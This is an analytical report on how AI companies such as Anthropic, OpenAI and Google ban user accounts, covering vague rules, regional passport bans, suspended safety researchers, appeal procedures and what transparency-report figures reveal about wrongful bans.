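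The penalty is also unclear. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, noted that the policy doesn't explicitly mention bans for this offence. The line about cruelty doesn't, but the general sentence on penalties covers the whole policy, so the published text would support a ban. Anthropic seems to intend something milder, as Kimmins reports that its main response will still be to have Claude end the conversation, which Claude has been able to do since August 2025. A vague rule is tolerable if breaking it only ends a conversation, but much less so if the user loses their account and everything in it.

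### The Russian passports

In the passport dispute, users had already lost their accounts. Anthropic's usage policy forbids access that violates its Supported Regions Policy, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind business customers to the same regional rules.

Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) sets out whom those rules exclude. People physically in an unsupported country, such as Russia or China, can't use Claude. Nor can companies registered there or their employees, even employees who live elsewhere. The rules also exclude companies controlled by people or organisations from those countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies more than 50% owned by entities in unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, one of its worries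 was that such companies could use Claude to speed up their own AI development.

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) found no mention of nationality or citizenship in the policy. The help page on identity checks doesn't mention nationality either. It lists four reasons for a ban after verification: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating the account from an unsupported location, breaking the terms of service, and being under 18.

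The published text therefore gives no basis for banning someone only for holding a Russian passport. But the passport could be evidence of something the text does cover. The subscriber in New Zealand might have opened the account while still in Russia, or might work remotely for a Russian company. These are only guesses. In either case, Anthropic would have been applying a published rule, and the subscriber could not have reversed the ban by proving where they live now.

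The evidence is mixed on whether a passport from an unsupported country is enough to get a user banned. Users said that Anthropic blocked them as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport, which suggests that the passport was the reason. But some people with Chinese passports passed the same check, although China is also unsupported. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* adds that an identity check can follow a login from an unsupported region. Before it asked for passports, Anthropic may already have suspected some users because of where they had logged in.

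Anthropic's letters didn't clear this up, because they mentioned signals without describing them. One letter, which a user in Georgia published, added only that staff had confirmed the signals. Anthropic could have sent the same letter to someone who worked for a Moscow bank, someone who had opened an account while on holiday in Russia, or someone it had mistaken for a resident of Russia.

Anthropic has published its rules, but many people don't know them. On 11 November, Russian news outlets and Telegram channels reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies who live abroad. Meduza compared the May and November versions of the list of supported countries, found them identical and concluded that the rule wasn't new. Russians abroad have to read a usage policy, a regional policy and a help page together to work out whether they may use Claude. Anthropic could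 make this easier by publishing a few worked examples, such as a Russian citizen who has settled in New Zealand and a contractor in Tbilisi whose client is in Moscow.

### Researchers whose tests look like attacks

Safety researchers are especially likely to break usage policies, because they have to do what the policies forbid. To find out whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, someone has to ask it. Researchers also use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to produce output its developer tried to prevent. Criminals use them too, and a classifier that has only the text may not be able to tell the two groups apart.

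Longpre and colleagues report that by early 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection had all suspended people who were doing research in the public interest. They kept most of the details private to protect the researchers, but they did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him after he showed that its image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". It gave no warning or refund, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars. Much of the other evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who acknowledge that this leaves out people who were too worried to do such research at all.

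They proposed a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to punish research that follows agreed conditions. In the first part, which is legal, a company would promise not to sue researchers acting in good faith under American hacking and copyright laws, and would waive any terms of service that prohibited their work. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could no longer be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were at the time. The promise would not protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

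The second part deals with accounts, since a company can ban people without suing them. One option is for universities or non-profit organisations to approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys (codes that identify who is sending requests) and would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan did something similar for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Outside approval would take the choice of researchers away from the company being tested, though Longpre and colleagues recognised that companies could still choose only a few partners or exclude their critics.

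The alternative is to let the company suspend accounts as usual but give researchers a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review. The company would have to restore the account of anyone found to have acted in good faith. This is easier for companies to accept, but a researcher could still lose weeks of work before winning an appeal.

Longpre and colleagues argued that the safe harbour wouldn't help criminals, because it protects people according to what they did, which a reviewer judges afterwards. This is convincing for lawsuits, which also come afterwards, but less so for access to a model. If someone pretends to be a researcher and obtains working instructions for a pathogen, closing the account later doesn't take the instructions back. On subjects that dangerous, approval in advance is much safer than an appeal.

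Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, although the authors found the scope ambiguous. Anthropic's current policy still forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so the company decides who may test its own product in this way. By contrast, Anthropic exempts research from its rule on cruelty, so a researcher can insult Claude for weeks as an experiment without such permission.

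The rules are clearer for people who use Claude to look for flaws in other systems. Anthropic allows this on systems they own or operate, with the owner's authorisation, or within the scope of a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. Legitimate testers and criminals may send identical requests, but a reviewer can check each of these conditions by asking the tester for a contract or looking up the bounty programme.

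Anthropic's automatic blocks may affect even authorised testers. The company therefore has a Cyber Verification Program and a similar Life Sciences Verification Program, each with its own eligibility criteria, through which people can apply for access with "adjusted safeguards". This is close to the advance approval that Longpre and colleagues wanted, except that researchers apply to Anthropic instead of an independent body.

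These programmes are meant to reduce blocks, but the usage policy doesn't promise that verified users won't be banned. Some of the people who complained in June that OpenAI had deactivated their accounts said it had already approved them for wider access as security specialists. If they were right, OpenAI had checked who they were and then banned them for the kind of work it had approved. A provider could avoid this by having a person review every verified account before closing it. There can't be many such accounts, and the provider already has the information a reviewer would need.

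### Whether precise rules help evaders

Providers have a reasonable objection to precise rules. If a policy defines spam as more than 100 identical messages, spammers will send 99 or change a word in each, whereas a vague rule lets the provider ban them anyway.

A provider can describe what it forbids without revealing how it catches people. Anthropic, for example, had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Its rules against this were scattered across four sections, so it combined them in a new section on deceptive campaigns and made them more explicit. They now cover hidden sponsorship, networks of outlets that conceal a common owner, and fake websites meant to influence the answers that AI systems give. A propagandist could have guessed that Anthropic objects to networks of fake news sites, and the section doesn't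 reveal how the company detected the last one.

Penalties are harder to publish without helping abusers. If a provider announces that it bans people after three violations, abusers know that they can commit two and then open a new account. But the provider could publish a sequence of warnings for minor offences, where two violations do little damage, and keep the right to ban people immediately for serious ones. It could also keep a catch-all clause for unforeseen abuse, and promise to warn people before banning them under it unless the danger is serious. Users who couldn't have known that something was forbidden would then get a chance to stop, and the provider could add the offence to its rules in the next update.

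The same goes for some of the evidence providers rely on. Users have reported bans on Russians who live abroad without a residence permit. Suppose Anthropic does treat people with Russian passports as living in Russia unless they show a residence permit from another country. If it published this rule, evaders would learn that they need a foreign permit, but faking one is much harder than faking a location with a VPN. Russians who do live abroad would know what to send.

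## Notice, reasons and appeals inside the company

Any banned user needs to know what to send to appeal and where to send it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept appeals, though OpenAI added an appeal route to its terms only in November 2023, according to *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023).

### From the notice to the appeal form

OpenAI normally announces a ban by email. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber of more than three years described an email sent on 9 July 2026. It said that OpenAI had detected activity its policies didn't allow and had ended access immediately. The email included the user's "organisation" ID, which OpenAI assigns even to individual accounts, but didn't describe the activity. Other users say that OpenAI named a broad category, such as "cyber abuse" in *Account Deactivated for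 "Cyber Abuse"*. Some people seem to get no email at all. *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident* describes a user who found out from an error message at login. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* promises only that the company "may notify" users with details and reasons.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to end access "at any time without notice" if it believes a user has broken the terms. In practice, it does send emails, such as those Russian users received about unspecified signals.

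Google shows an explanation when the user tries to sign in, and sometimes also sends an email or text message. Noah, the developer whose account Google disabled by mistake in November, also learned from the notice that Google would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027 (Copes, 2026, *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*). As written, Google's general terms are the most generous of the three. In a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such contracts, Google promises advance notice "when reasonably possible", a description of the reason, and a chance to clarify the issue.

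The table compares what the companies have published about appeals. The Google column is about losing a whole Google account.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where to appeal | Link in the email, or a web form | Form on claude.ai, after logging in | "Start Appeal" button, after signing in |
| Deadline for the company's answer | Not stated | Not stated | None, but most take two business days |
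| Who reviews it | "Our team"; not stated whether a person reads every appeal | The Safeguards team; not stated whether a person reads every appeal | A "Google reviewer" for second appeals; not stated for first ones |
| Second appeal | Not stated; some rejection letters rule it out | Not stated | Up to two for some violations; not stated for others |
| Data | Not stated on the ban page; staff point users to a privacy portal | Users can export it themselves, with exceptions | Users may be able to download some of it, with exceptions |
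| Refund | None unless the law requires it | None after a violation; partial if Anthropic ends the subscription for another reason | Not stated on the ban page |

Filing an appeal can be difficult for someone who has lost access. Anthropic accepts its appeal form only from people logged in to the banned account. OpenAI asks for a user ID and an organisation ID, which someone who never got the emailed notice may not have. *False Positive Account Deactivation* reports that OpenAI's notice suggested contacting the help centre but contained no appeal link, and that the ban blocked the writer's access to the help chat.

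### An accusation the user can answer

An appeal is likely to correct a mistake only if the user knows the specific accusation and the reply goes to someone who did not make the original decision and has the authority to reverse the ban. The company also has to answer within a reasonable time and repair the loss if the user wins.

Naming even a broad category of violation helps a user a little. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, seeyoshirun wrote that OpenAI had banned them over child sexual abuse material. They replied that they wrote erotic fiction and that every character in a sexual scene was at least 22. That defence is relevant, whether or not it is true. If OpenAI had identified the passage, seeyoshirun could also have pointed to the characters' ages in it.

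rvarella, in a different thread called *Account Deactivated*, denied having done what OpenAI's email claimed but said they didn't understand the accusation, and asked how they could disprove it. Another user, in *ChatGPT Pro account deactivated during second month of subscription without specific explanation*, listed what they wanted to know: the policy, the content or behaviour, the product involved, and what would happen to the subscription. OpenAI could answer all of this in four lines of an email.

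None of the three companies explains on its main page on bans why it withholds such detail. OpenAI's staff tell people on the forum that they can't safely discuss individual accounts in public. That is a good reason to keep the details off a forum, but not to leave them out of a private email.

The better argument for vague notices is that detailed ones help malicious users get around a provider's defences. If Google told a fraudster that it had linked 50 accounts through one payment card, the fraudster would use more cards next time. A banned user in *Appeal Request*, a thread on Google's developer forum, supposed that this was why Google keeps its notices vague, but too quickly dismissed the reason as "security through obscurity".

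As with published rules, though, a company can say what it objects to without saying how it found out. Suppose OpenAI wrote to a user, "On 3 June you asked for a program that steals passwords." A criminal would learn nothing from this, since they already know what they asked for. A teacher could explain that they wanted an example for a security class. Bans based on links between accounts are harder to explain safely, because the link is both the accusation and the method of detection. Even then, a provider could tell a user that it believes they run a dozen other accounts, without mentioning the card that linked them.

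### Who reads the appeal

None of the three companies promises that a different person will review an appeal. Anthropic sends appeals to its Safeguards team. When it has put a whole organisation on hold, members can click a button to ask this team "to take another look", which suggests that the same team also reviewed the case the first time. Google says that a reviewer will re-evaluate a second appeal, but does not say that this reviewer will be new to the case.

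Users often suspect that nobody reads their appeals. OpenAI rejected seeyoshirun's appeal 16 minutes after confirming receipt, and seeyoshirun argued that no human could have reviewed a long account history so quickly. That is surely true of the whole history, but a person could read one flagged conversation and seeyoshirun's explanation in 16 minutes, so the rejection could have been automatic or a quick human decision.

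The subscriber banned on 9 July has a stronger complaint. They say OpenAI first replied that the ban was an error and that it would restore the account, but it didn't. Two days later, they say, it wrote that it was upholding its decision "to issue a warning" and would consider no more appeals. If the user quoted these messages accurately, at least one was wrong about the case, and anyone who had looked at the account would have seen that it was banned rather than given a warning.

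The user banned on 25 June quoted nearly the same rejection, including the refusal to consider further appeals, so OpenAI evidently uses a template. A reviewer can read a case carefully and then send a standard letter, so the wording is weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI reviewed the appeals. Refusing further appeals is more harmful, because a company may discover its own mistake after it has rejected an appeal.

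After OpenAI's mass suspension on 5 June, reviewers who didn't yet know about the fault behind it may have upheld bans that the fault had caused. rvarella received a ban email that day, and then what they called an automated rejection. A staff member suggested a "reappeal", but rvarella answered that the system didn't allow one. The staff member then reported that the appropriate team had reviewed the account and that the outcome was unchanged. Another staff member told Madbaron that OpenAI might have processed their appeal before it rolled out the fix. OpenAI may have had good grounds for both bans, but it could reopen every rejected appeal from the affected days without waiting for users to ask.

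The person reviewing an appeal also needs the power to reverse the ban. OpenAI promises to reverse a ban when an appeal succeeds, and Anthropic's published figures show that it restores some accounts. But the staff users manage to reach often can't reverse bans. A paying Google customer wrote in *Google AI Pro subscriber* that Google's subscription support team declined to pass on an appeal and sent them to the support site of GitHub, a different company.

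Some bans can be reversed only by someone with authority over the policy. In February 2026, Google cut off people who had used their Antigravity login with outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, said in a post quoted by VentureBeat that heavy "malicious usage" had degraded the service and that Google had needed to stop that usage quickly. He accepted that some users hadn't known about the rule and promised them a way to regain access. Google's staff later announced "a system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts", according to *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*. An ordinary reviewer checking each appeal against the rules would probably have rejected most of them, since these people had used the forbidden tools.

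### Waiting times, lost work and refunds

Of the three companies, only Google tells users how long an appeal is likely to take. It estimates in a guide that most requests take two business days, though some take longer. OpenAI promises to respond "as promptly as possible". Anthropic warns that its replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and a rise in email.

Users report appeal waits of 16 minutes to about a month. One person in the *Appeal Request* thread had filled in Google's form several times in two weeks. These complaints can't show how long appeals typically take, because people who get their accounts back quickly have little reason to write about it. But without a deadline, a company can leave an appeal unanswered indefinitely without having to record a rejection.

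The companies do set deadlines for users. OpenAI, for instance, gives customers in Italy 60 days to verify their age. If they miss the deadline, it disables their account until they verify.

While users wait, they may be unable to access their work. Anthropic handles this best. Users banned from its consumer plans can log in to export their data or delete their account without contacting anyone, although Anthropic may limit what they can export depending on the violation. But No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign for appeal rights, reports that a paying Claude user in California, the father of a campaigner called Amy, could not view or export old conversations after a ban. Anthropic may have added the export option later or restricted this user's data. Its terms also allow it to delete a banned user's data, and they don't set a waiting period.

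OpenAI doesn't mention exports on its page about bans. rvarella, who said the account held years of work, learned about the privacy portal only from the last reply before staff closed the thread. Google may refuse downloads in cases involving legal requests, hijacking or especially serious content, such as child abuse. It makes sense to stop a hijacker from downloading someone's email, but Google sometimes mistakes the owner for a hijacker, as Noah found. The owner may then be unable to download anything until Google corrects the mistake.

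Anthropic gives no refund if it bans a subscriber for a violation. If it ends a subscription for any other reason, it refunds the unused part, provided the user bought it on Anthropic's website. A wrongly banned subscriber could argue that Anthropic owes them a refund because there was no violation, but in practice they would first have to persuade Anthropic that the ban was wrong. Customers in the UK and the European Economic Area may also get a partial refund within 14 days of purchase, according to Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*. Apple decides on refunds for subscriptions bought through its app store.

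OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) make payments non-refundable except where the law requires otherwise. In *Regarding the account being banned after a successful renewal*, cryusxin reported losing an account four hours after paying to renew it. When they asked for a refund, staff told them to email support.

A refund would not cover a user's lost work. As far as the law allows, OpenAI excludes liability for lost profits and data and caps what it owes at $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap uses six months instead of 12. For someone who pays $20 a month, the caps are $240 and $120.

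Even a successful appeal may not restore all of a user's access. In *Antigravity unban appeal*, a user said that Google had reinstated their access to Gemini but that Antigravity still failed on every prompt. They thought a restriction was still in place, though the error messages they posted could also indicate a technical fault.

### Warnings and partial restrictions

Many violations don't call for a ban, and a mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken ban. OpenAI's lesser penalties include warnings, limits on sharing, and hiding a custom GPT from its public store. The company considers how serious the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before. Anthropic also sends warnings, which users can dispute by email. When a business uses its API, Anthropic bases warnings on violations across the whole account, so a developer may get a warning because of what its customers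 typed.

OpenAI's procedure for GPTs shows how a partial restriction can work. If OpenAI stops a user from sharing a GPT, the user can edit it to comply with the rules or appeal. During the appeal, they can't edit the GPT but may still be able to use it privately, which protects the public while leaving the owner with a working tool. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* needs correcting, because the text under "If the appeal is denied" is a copy of the text for approved appeals. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, with a standard retirement date of 11 December 2026.

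On 30 November 2026, after the outcry over Noah's account, Google said its "standard approach" to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity was to warn people first and then disable only that service. Antigravity's new terms followed a day later. Sharma reports that they also promise "an appeal path for re-enablement". The clause doesn't mention a warning.

The statement also doesn't match Google's *Your account is disabled*, where the company still writes that people who break one product's rules may lose access to that product or to every Google service. Mohan gave a similar assurance in February, saying that people who had used OpenClaw lost only Antigravity, but PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some of them said Google had disabled their entire accounts. One posted an email from Google as evidence, but it cited a policy violation without mentioning OpenClaw, so it doesn't establish the cause.

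For suspected hijacking, Google's text-message checks may work better than appeals, since Sundar Pichai expects them to let people fix such problems "in seconds". But a code sent to a phone confirms only that the user controls the phone number, so it can't help someone accused of writing malware prove that they were teaching a class.

Providers could also give banned users read-only access, which would let them open and copy their old work but not send new requests. None of the three companies offers this on its page about bans, although Anthropic's export option comes close. A provider could withhold dangerous or illegal material. With read-only access, the subscriber who lost more than 30 custom GPTs could at least have copied their instructions while the appeal was pending.

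### Peter Steinberger and appeals by publicity

Early on 10 April 2026, Anthropic suspended the Claude account of Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, citing "suspicious activity". Steinberger posted a screenshot of the notice on X and said the ban would make it harder to keep OpenClaw working with Claude. According to Speak's *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude*, Anthropic restored the account later that morning, after the post had gained attention. *Anthropic Briefly Suspends OpenClaw Founder's Claude Access, Quickly Reinstates Account* attributes the reinstatement to a review. Both reports may be right, since the attention could have prompted the review.

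Other well-publicised cases also ended quickly. Belo, the Argentine company whose technology chief posted about its suspension, waited about 15 hours, and Noah waited less than a day. When the software founder Steve Ruiz wrote that he was terrified to use a Gemini subscription, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind replied, "we will fix, you have my word." Kilpatrick also contacted Ed Andersen, the developer with the frozen payments account. Sharma points out that most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form.

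rvarella made the same complaint from the other side, writing that they didn't have "thousands of followers to make noise". Amy's father sent several follow-up emails over three to four weeks and, according to No AI Lockout, never heard from a human. The final reply cited a violation of the usage policy without identifying it.

These cases don't prove that publicity changes the outcome. Journalists are more likely to cover a famous developer's ban than a stranger's, and a reversed ban makes a better story. Some of the publicised bans may also have been such obvious mistakes that an ordinary appeal would have worked. People don't always need publicity to regain access, either. OpenAI restored accounts in bulk after its June fault, and Google's automated unban was for everyone it had cut off over outside tools.

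Publicity seems to get people a second look. A user called seeyoshirun, who wasn't famous, posted on OpenAI's forum after a rejection that barred further appeals, and a staff member took up the case again. A post by another user, rvarella, also led staff to check the account, but OpenAI still refused to restore it. A second review by someone new would give every user the second look that a few now get by posting publicly. It would also help the companies, whose staff now choose cases partly by how many people are angry about them.

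### What the campaigners want

No AI Lockout has five demands: clear reasons for bans, real human review, warnings when appropriate, access to data after a ban, and "a meaningful path back". The campaigners compare AI tools to public libraries, saying people increasingly need the tools for school and work. They say they aren't asking companies to give up safety.

Anthropic already meets most of the demand for data access, and all three companies give some warnings. Human review would cost more, but probably not a great deal. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, according to figures the campaign reproduces. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take 13,000 hours, or the work of about 14 full-time people for those six months. Appeals have probably increased since, because Anthropic now bans many more accounts, but a company of its size can afford a much larger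 team.

The demand for a way to regain access is the hardest to assess. It makes sense for people who connected Antigravity to a forbidden tool without knowing the rule, and Google's unban gave them that chance. It is much harder to justify for people who uploaded images of child abuse, but the campaign's list doesn't exclude them.

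## What transparency reports show about bans and errors

Complaints from banned users can't show how often providers make mistakes. Transparency reports, in which providers periodically publish their total bans and appeals, also cover users who never complain in public. Anthropic publishes these totals every six months, but OpenAI doesn't publish worldwide totals.

### Anthropic's figures

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
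| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals. The overturn rate more than tripled in the first half of 2026, which is too large an increase to be due to rounding.

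In its first two reports, Anthropic described the bans as resulting only from violations of its usage policy. In the report for late 2025, it added violations of its terms of service and its regional policy. Bans roughly doubled in that period, but the nearly eightfold jump came six months later, when the wording was the same, so the new wording doesn't explain the jump. Anthropic may have been counting regional bans all along and only mentioned them later.

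None of the four reports defines a banned account. Jodel, a small social media platform, says that its figures include temporary bans, and it counts banned accounts separately from the actions it took against them. Anthropic does neither. One fraudster's 10,000 accounts would presumably count as 10,000 bans, so the number of people banned could be far below 11.4 million. Readers also can't tell whether the total includes accounts that Anthropic suspended for a few hours and then restored.

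The child safety figures in the same reports changed units. Anthropic counted 5,005 "pieces of content" reported in late 2025, but 15,079 "reports" in early 2026. One report can cover several images, so the amount of content reported may have more than tripled.

### Why the overturn rate rose

Between Anthropic's last two reporting periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. If appeals had succeeded at the earlier rate, the latest period's 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 reversals. Anthropic reversed about 29,000 more bans than that.

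The simplest explanation is that Anthropic made more mistakes. It was banning far more accounts, perhaps with new detectors or lower thresholds. A few large faults could also explain the extra reversals, if Anthropic restored the accounts through its appeals system. The one well-known case from those months, the suspension of Belo, affected about 60 accounts. Nearly 500 mistakes of that size would be needed to produce the extra reversals.

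Anthropic may also have banned people for different reasons. A user accused of living in an unsupported country can send a utility bill, whereas someone accused of planning a cyberattack has no document that proves otherwise. A larger share of bans over location or identity would lead to more successful appeals even if Anthropic's initial decisions were no worse.

Alternatively, reviewers may have become more generous or better at spotting mistakes. At 15 minutes each, 398,000 appeals would occupy more than 100 full-time reviewers for six months, compared with about 14 for the appeals of late 2025. Unless Anthropic hired on that scale or had reviewers to spare, it must have spent less time on each appeal, used software to decide some of them or left many unanswered. The overturn rate in the table counts unanswered appeals as rejections, so if many were still waiting at the end of June, users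 won more than 10.6% of the appeals that Anthropic decided.

The users who appealed may also have been a different group. Appeals rose almost as fast as bans did, but they would have stayed near 52,000 if nearly all the extra bans had hit scripted accounts whose owners don't appeal. Either the extra bans caught a great many real people, or the owners of fake accounts also appeal, which they could do with a script.

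Anthropic's published figures don't favour any of these explanations over the others. The company could narrow them down by publishing figures it very likely has:

- **Reasons for bans.** Anthropic doesn't separate dangerous requests from fraud or forbidden locations. The only violation it counts separately is child abuse. Even if each of the 15,079 reports led to a separate ban, they would account for about 0.13% of bans.
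- **The automated share.** Readers can't tell how many bans a person approved, or whether those bans held up better on appeal.
- **Time to decision.** Anthropic doesn't publish how long users waited or how many appeals were pending.
- **Country.** Figures by country would show whether the regional rules were behind the jump.
- **Type of customer.** An error rate that is tolerable for free accounts opened an hour earlier would be alarming for businesses that had paid for years.

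Anthropic already gives a breakdown of its child safety reports, though its three categories add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained.

### From overturned bans to wrongful bans

The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.37% of all bans in the first half of 2026. This doesn't mean the other 99.63% were correct, since more than 96% of bans were never appealed. Applying the 10.6% overturn rate to every ban would give about 1.2 million errors, but that rate may not hold for bans that weren't appealed. Someone who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than someone who was running a scam, though an innocent person may never see the notice or may just switch to another chatbot.

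If every reversal corrected a mistake, the number of wrongful bans is the number of reversals divided by the share of wrongly banned users who appealed, then divided by the share of those appeals that succeeded. Both shares are unknown, so the table shows how many wrongful bans 42,000 reversals would imply under different assumptions. None of the assumed values is an estimate.

| Wrongly banned users who appealed | Wrongful bans if all their appeals succeeded | Wrongful bans if half succeeded |
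| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 84,000 (0.7% of bans) | 168,000 (1.5%) |
| 10% | 420,000 (3.7%) | 840,000 (7.4%) |
| 3.5%, the same as all banned users | 1.2 million (10.6%) | 2.4 million (21%) |

The published figures are consistent with both 84,000 wrongful bans and 2.4 million. The true number could be even lower, because not every reversal corrects a mistake. Anthropic might restore the account of someone who broke a rule but apologised or hadn't known about it, as Google did for everyone it had cut off for connecting Antigravity to outside tools. If half of Anthropic's reversals were made out of leniency, every number in the table would halve.

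A rising overturn rate is therefore not necessarily bad news, because a provider that starts reading appeals properly will reverse more bans. Overturn rates at other online services vary too widely to serve as a benchmark. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found that, in EU data for late 2025, YouTube reversed 9.6% of the moderation decisions users complained about, while the shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5%.

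### Checking a random sample

An outside review of randomly chosen bans measures wrongful bans much better than appeals data does. The reviewer picks bans from the full list and decides from the evidence whether each was justified. Every ban has the same chance of selection, whether or not the user appealed, so the sample includes users who gave up, users who never saw the notice and users whose appeals the provider wrongly rejected.

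If the reviewer checks 1,000 bans and finds that 100 were wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points either way. Across 11.4 million bans, that would mean between about 920,000 and 1.35 million mistakes, which is still a wide range but far narrower than the nearly thirtyfold range in the table above.

The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of bans, so a provider that bans ten times as many accounts doesn't need a larger sample. Halving the margin requires a sample four times as large.

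A single overall sample could still miss serious problems in a small group. If paying subscribers made up 1% of bans, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and the margin of error for that group would be nearly 19 points. The reviewer should draw separate samples for the groups that matter most, such as subscribers, business customers and people banned because of their location.

Reviewers will also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored companies on their openness for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, two people independently made each of 1,300 scoring decisions and disagreed on 138 of them (10.6%). If reviewers of bans disagreed that often, the example above would have about as many disagreements as mistakes. Two people should judge each case separately, a third should settle the differences, and the provider should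 publish how often the first two disagreed. At half an hour per person per case, the two initial reviews of 1,000 bans would take about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months' work for one person.

The reviewer, not the provider, has to draw the sample, and the provider has to hand over the original conversations and other evidence. Social media platforms often withhold the content that outside reviewers need to judge a case, according to the Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). AI providers would have a stronger excuse for withholding evidence, because it may include a user's private chats about their health or marriage. Reviewers could work on the provider's premises under a duty of confidentiality and publish only totals.

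OpenAI already does part of this internally. In its EU report for 2024, the company wrote that human raters periodically check the output of its moderation systems for accuracy. It could publish the results, though readers would still rely on OpenAI's own judgement of its mistakes.

To catch arbitrary bans as well as errors of fact, reviewers should also record whether a published rule covered what the user did.

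### What OpenAI, Google and xAI publish

OpenAI's worldwide *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, along with the company's reports of child abuse. It doesn't show how many accounts OpenAI closed, how many users appealed or how many got their accounts back.

OpenAI gives more detail in the reports it has to publish under the EU's Digital Services Act. The report for 2024 covers accounts OpenAI terminated for "content-related violations", a category that may exclude bans for fraud or for using ChatGPT from an unsupported country. OpenAI also stated in the report that a human agent reviews appeals against terminations, a commitment missing from its page on bans.

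For 2025, OpenAI reported its actions in the EU's standard spreadsheets, which sort them by type of violation, method of detection and kind of restriction. Anthropic's worldwide totals have no such breakdown. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counted warnings to users as suspensions of service, so the suspension figures include people who never lost access. OpenAI also counted each action separately, so hiding a user's content and closing their account over the same violation counts as two actions.

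The median times need similar care, because OpenAI calculated the figure for each broad category of violation as the median of its subcategories' medians, without weighting them by the number of cases. Suppose a category had two subcategories, one with 10,000 reports and a median time of one hour, and the other with two reports and a median of 99 hours. The published figure for the category would be 50 hours, even though OpenAI handled nearly half of all the reports within an hour.

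Anthropic's EU figures can't fill the gaps in its worldwide series either. They cover May to December 2025, which overlaps two of its half-year periods. They include only the Claude.ai features that fall under the DSA, and they also count web links that Anthropic's search supplier blocked on Anthropic's instructions. Anthropic wrote that the EU's format isn't always suitable for a service like Claude.ai, which seems fair, since the format suits public posts better than private chats.

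Readers also need the total number of users to work out what share lose their accounts. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports an average of 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search features in the EU for the six months to September 2026. That figure is too recent to match the 2025 ban figures, and it doesn't cover the rest of ChatGPT. Anthropic published only that it had well below 45 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to October 2025.

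Google's EU report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube. It doesn't cover the Gemini app, so it doesn't show how often Google cuts people off from its chatbot.

The best available evidence on xAI is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of how much AI companies disclose. xAI tied with Midjourney for the lowest score that year, 14 out of 100.

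### How the index treats enforcement

Five of the index's 100 questions concern usage policies. They cover whether a company discloses who may use its model, what they may use it for, how it enforces the policy, statistics on that enforcement, and how its rules vary by region. All 13 companies in the index got the points for the first two, so readers can partly work out their scores on the other three from the totals.

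| Company | Score on usage policy | What the score implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 5 out of 5 | Discloses its enforcement process and statistics |
| Google | 4 out of 5 | Lacks one of process, statistics and regional differences |
| OpenAI, xAI | 3 out of 5 | Each lacks at least one of process and statistics |
| Meta | 2 out of 5 | Lacks both process and statistics |

Anthropic's result is more impressive because the company didn't submit a report to the index. Wan and colleagues compiled its entry from public documents, while OpenAI, Google and Meta prepared their own reports and could add unpublished information.

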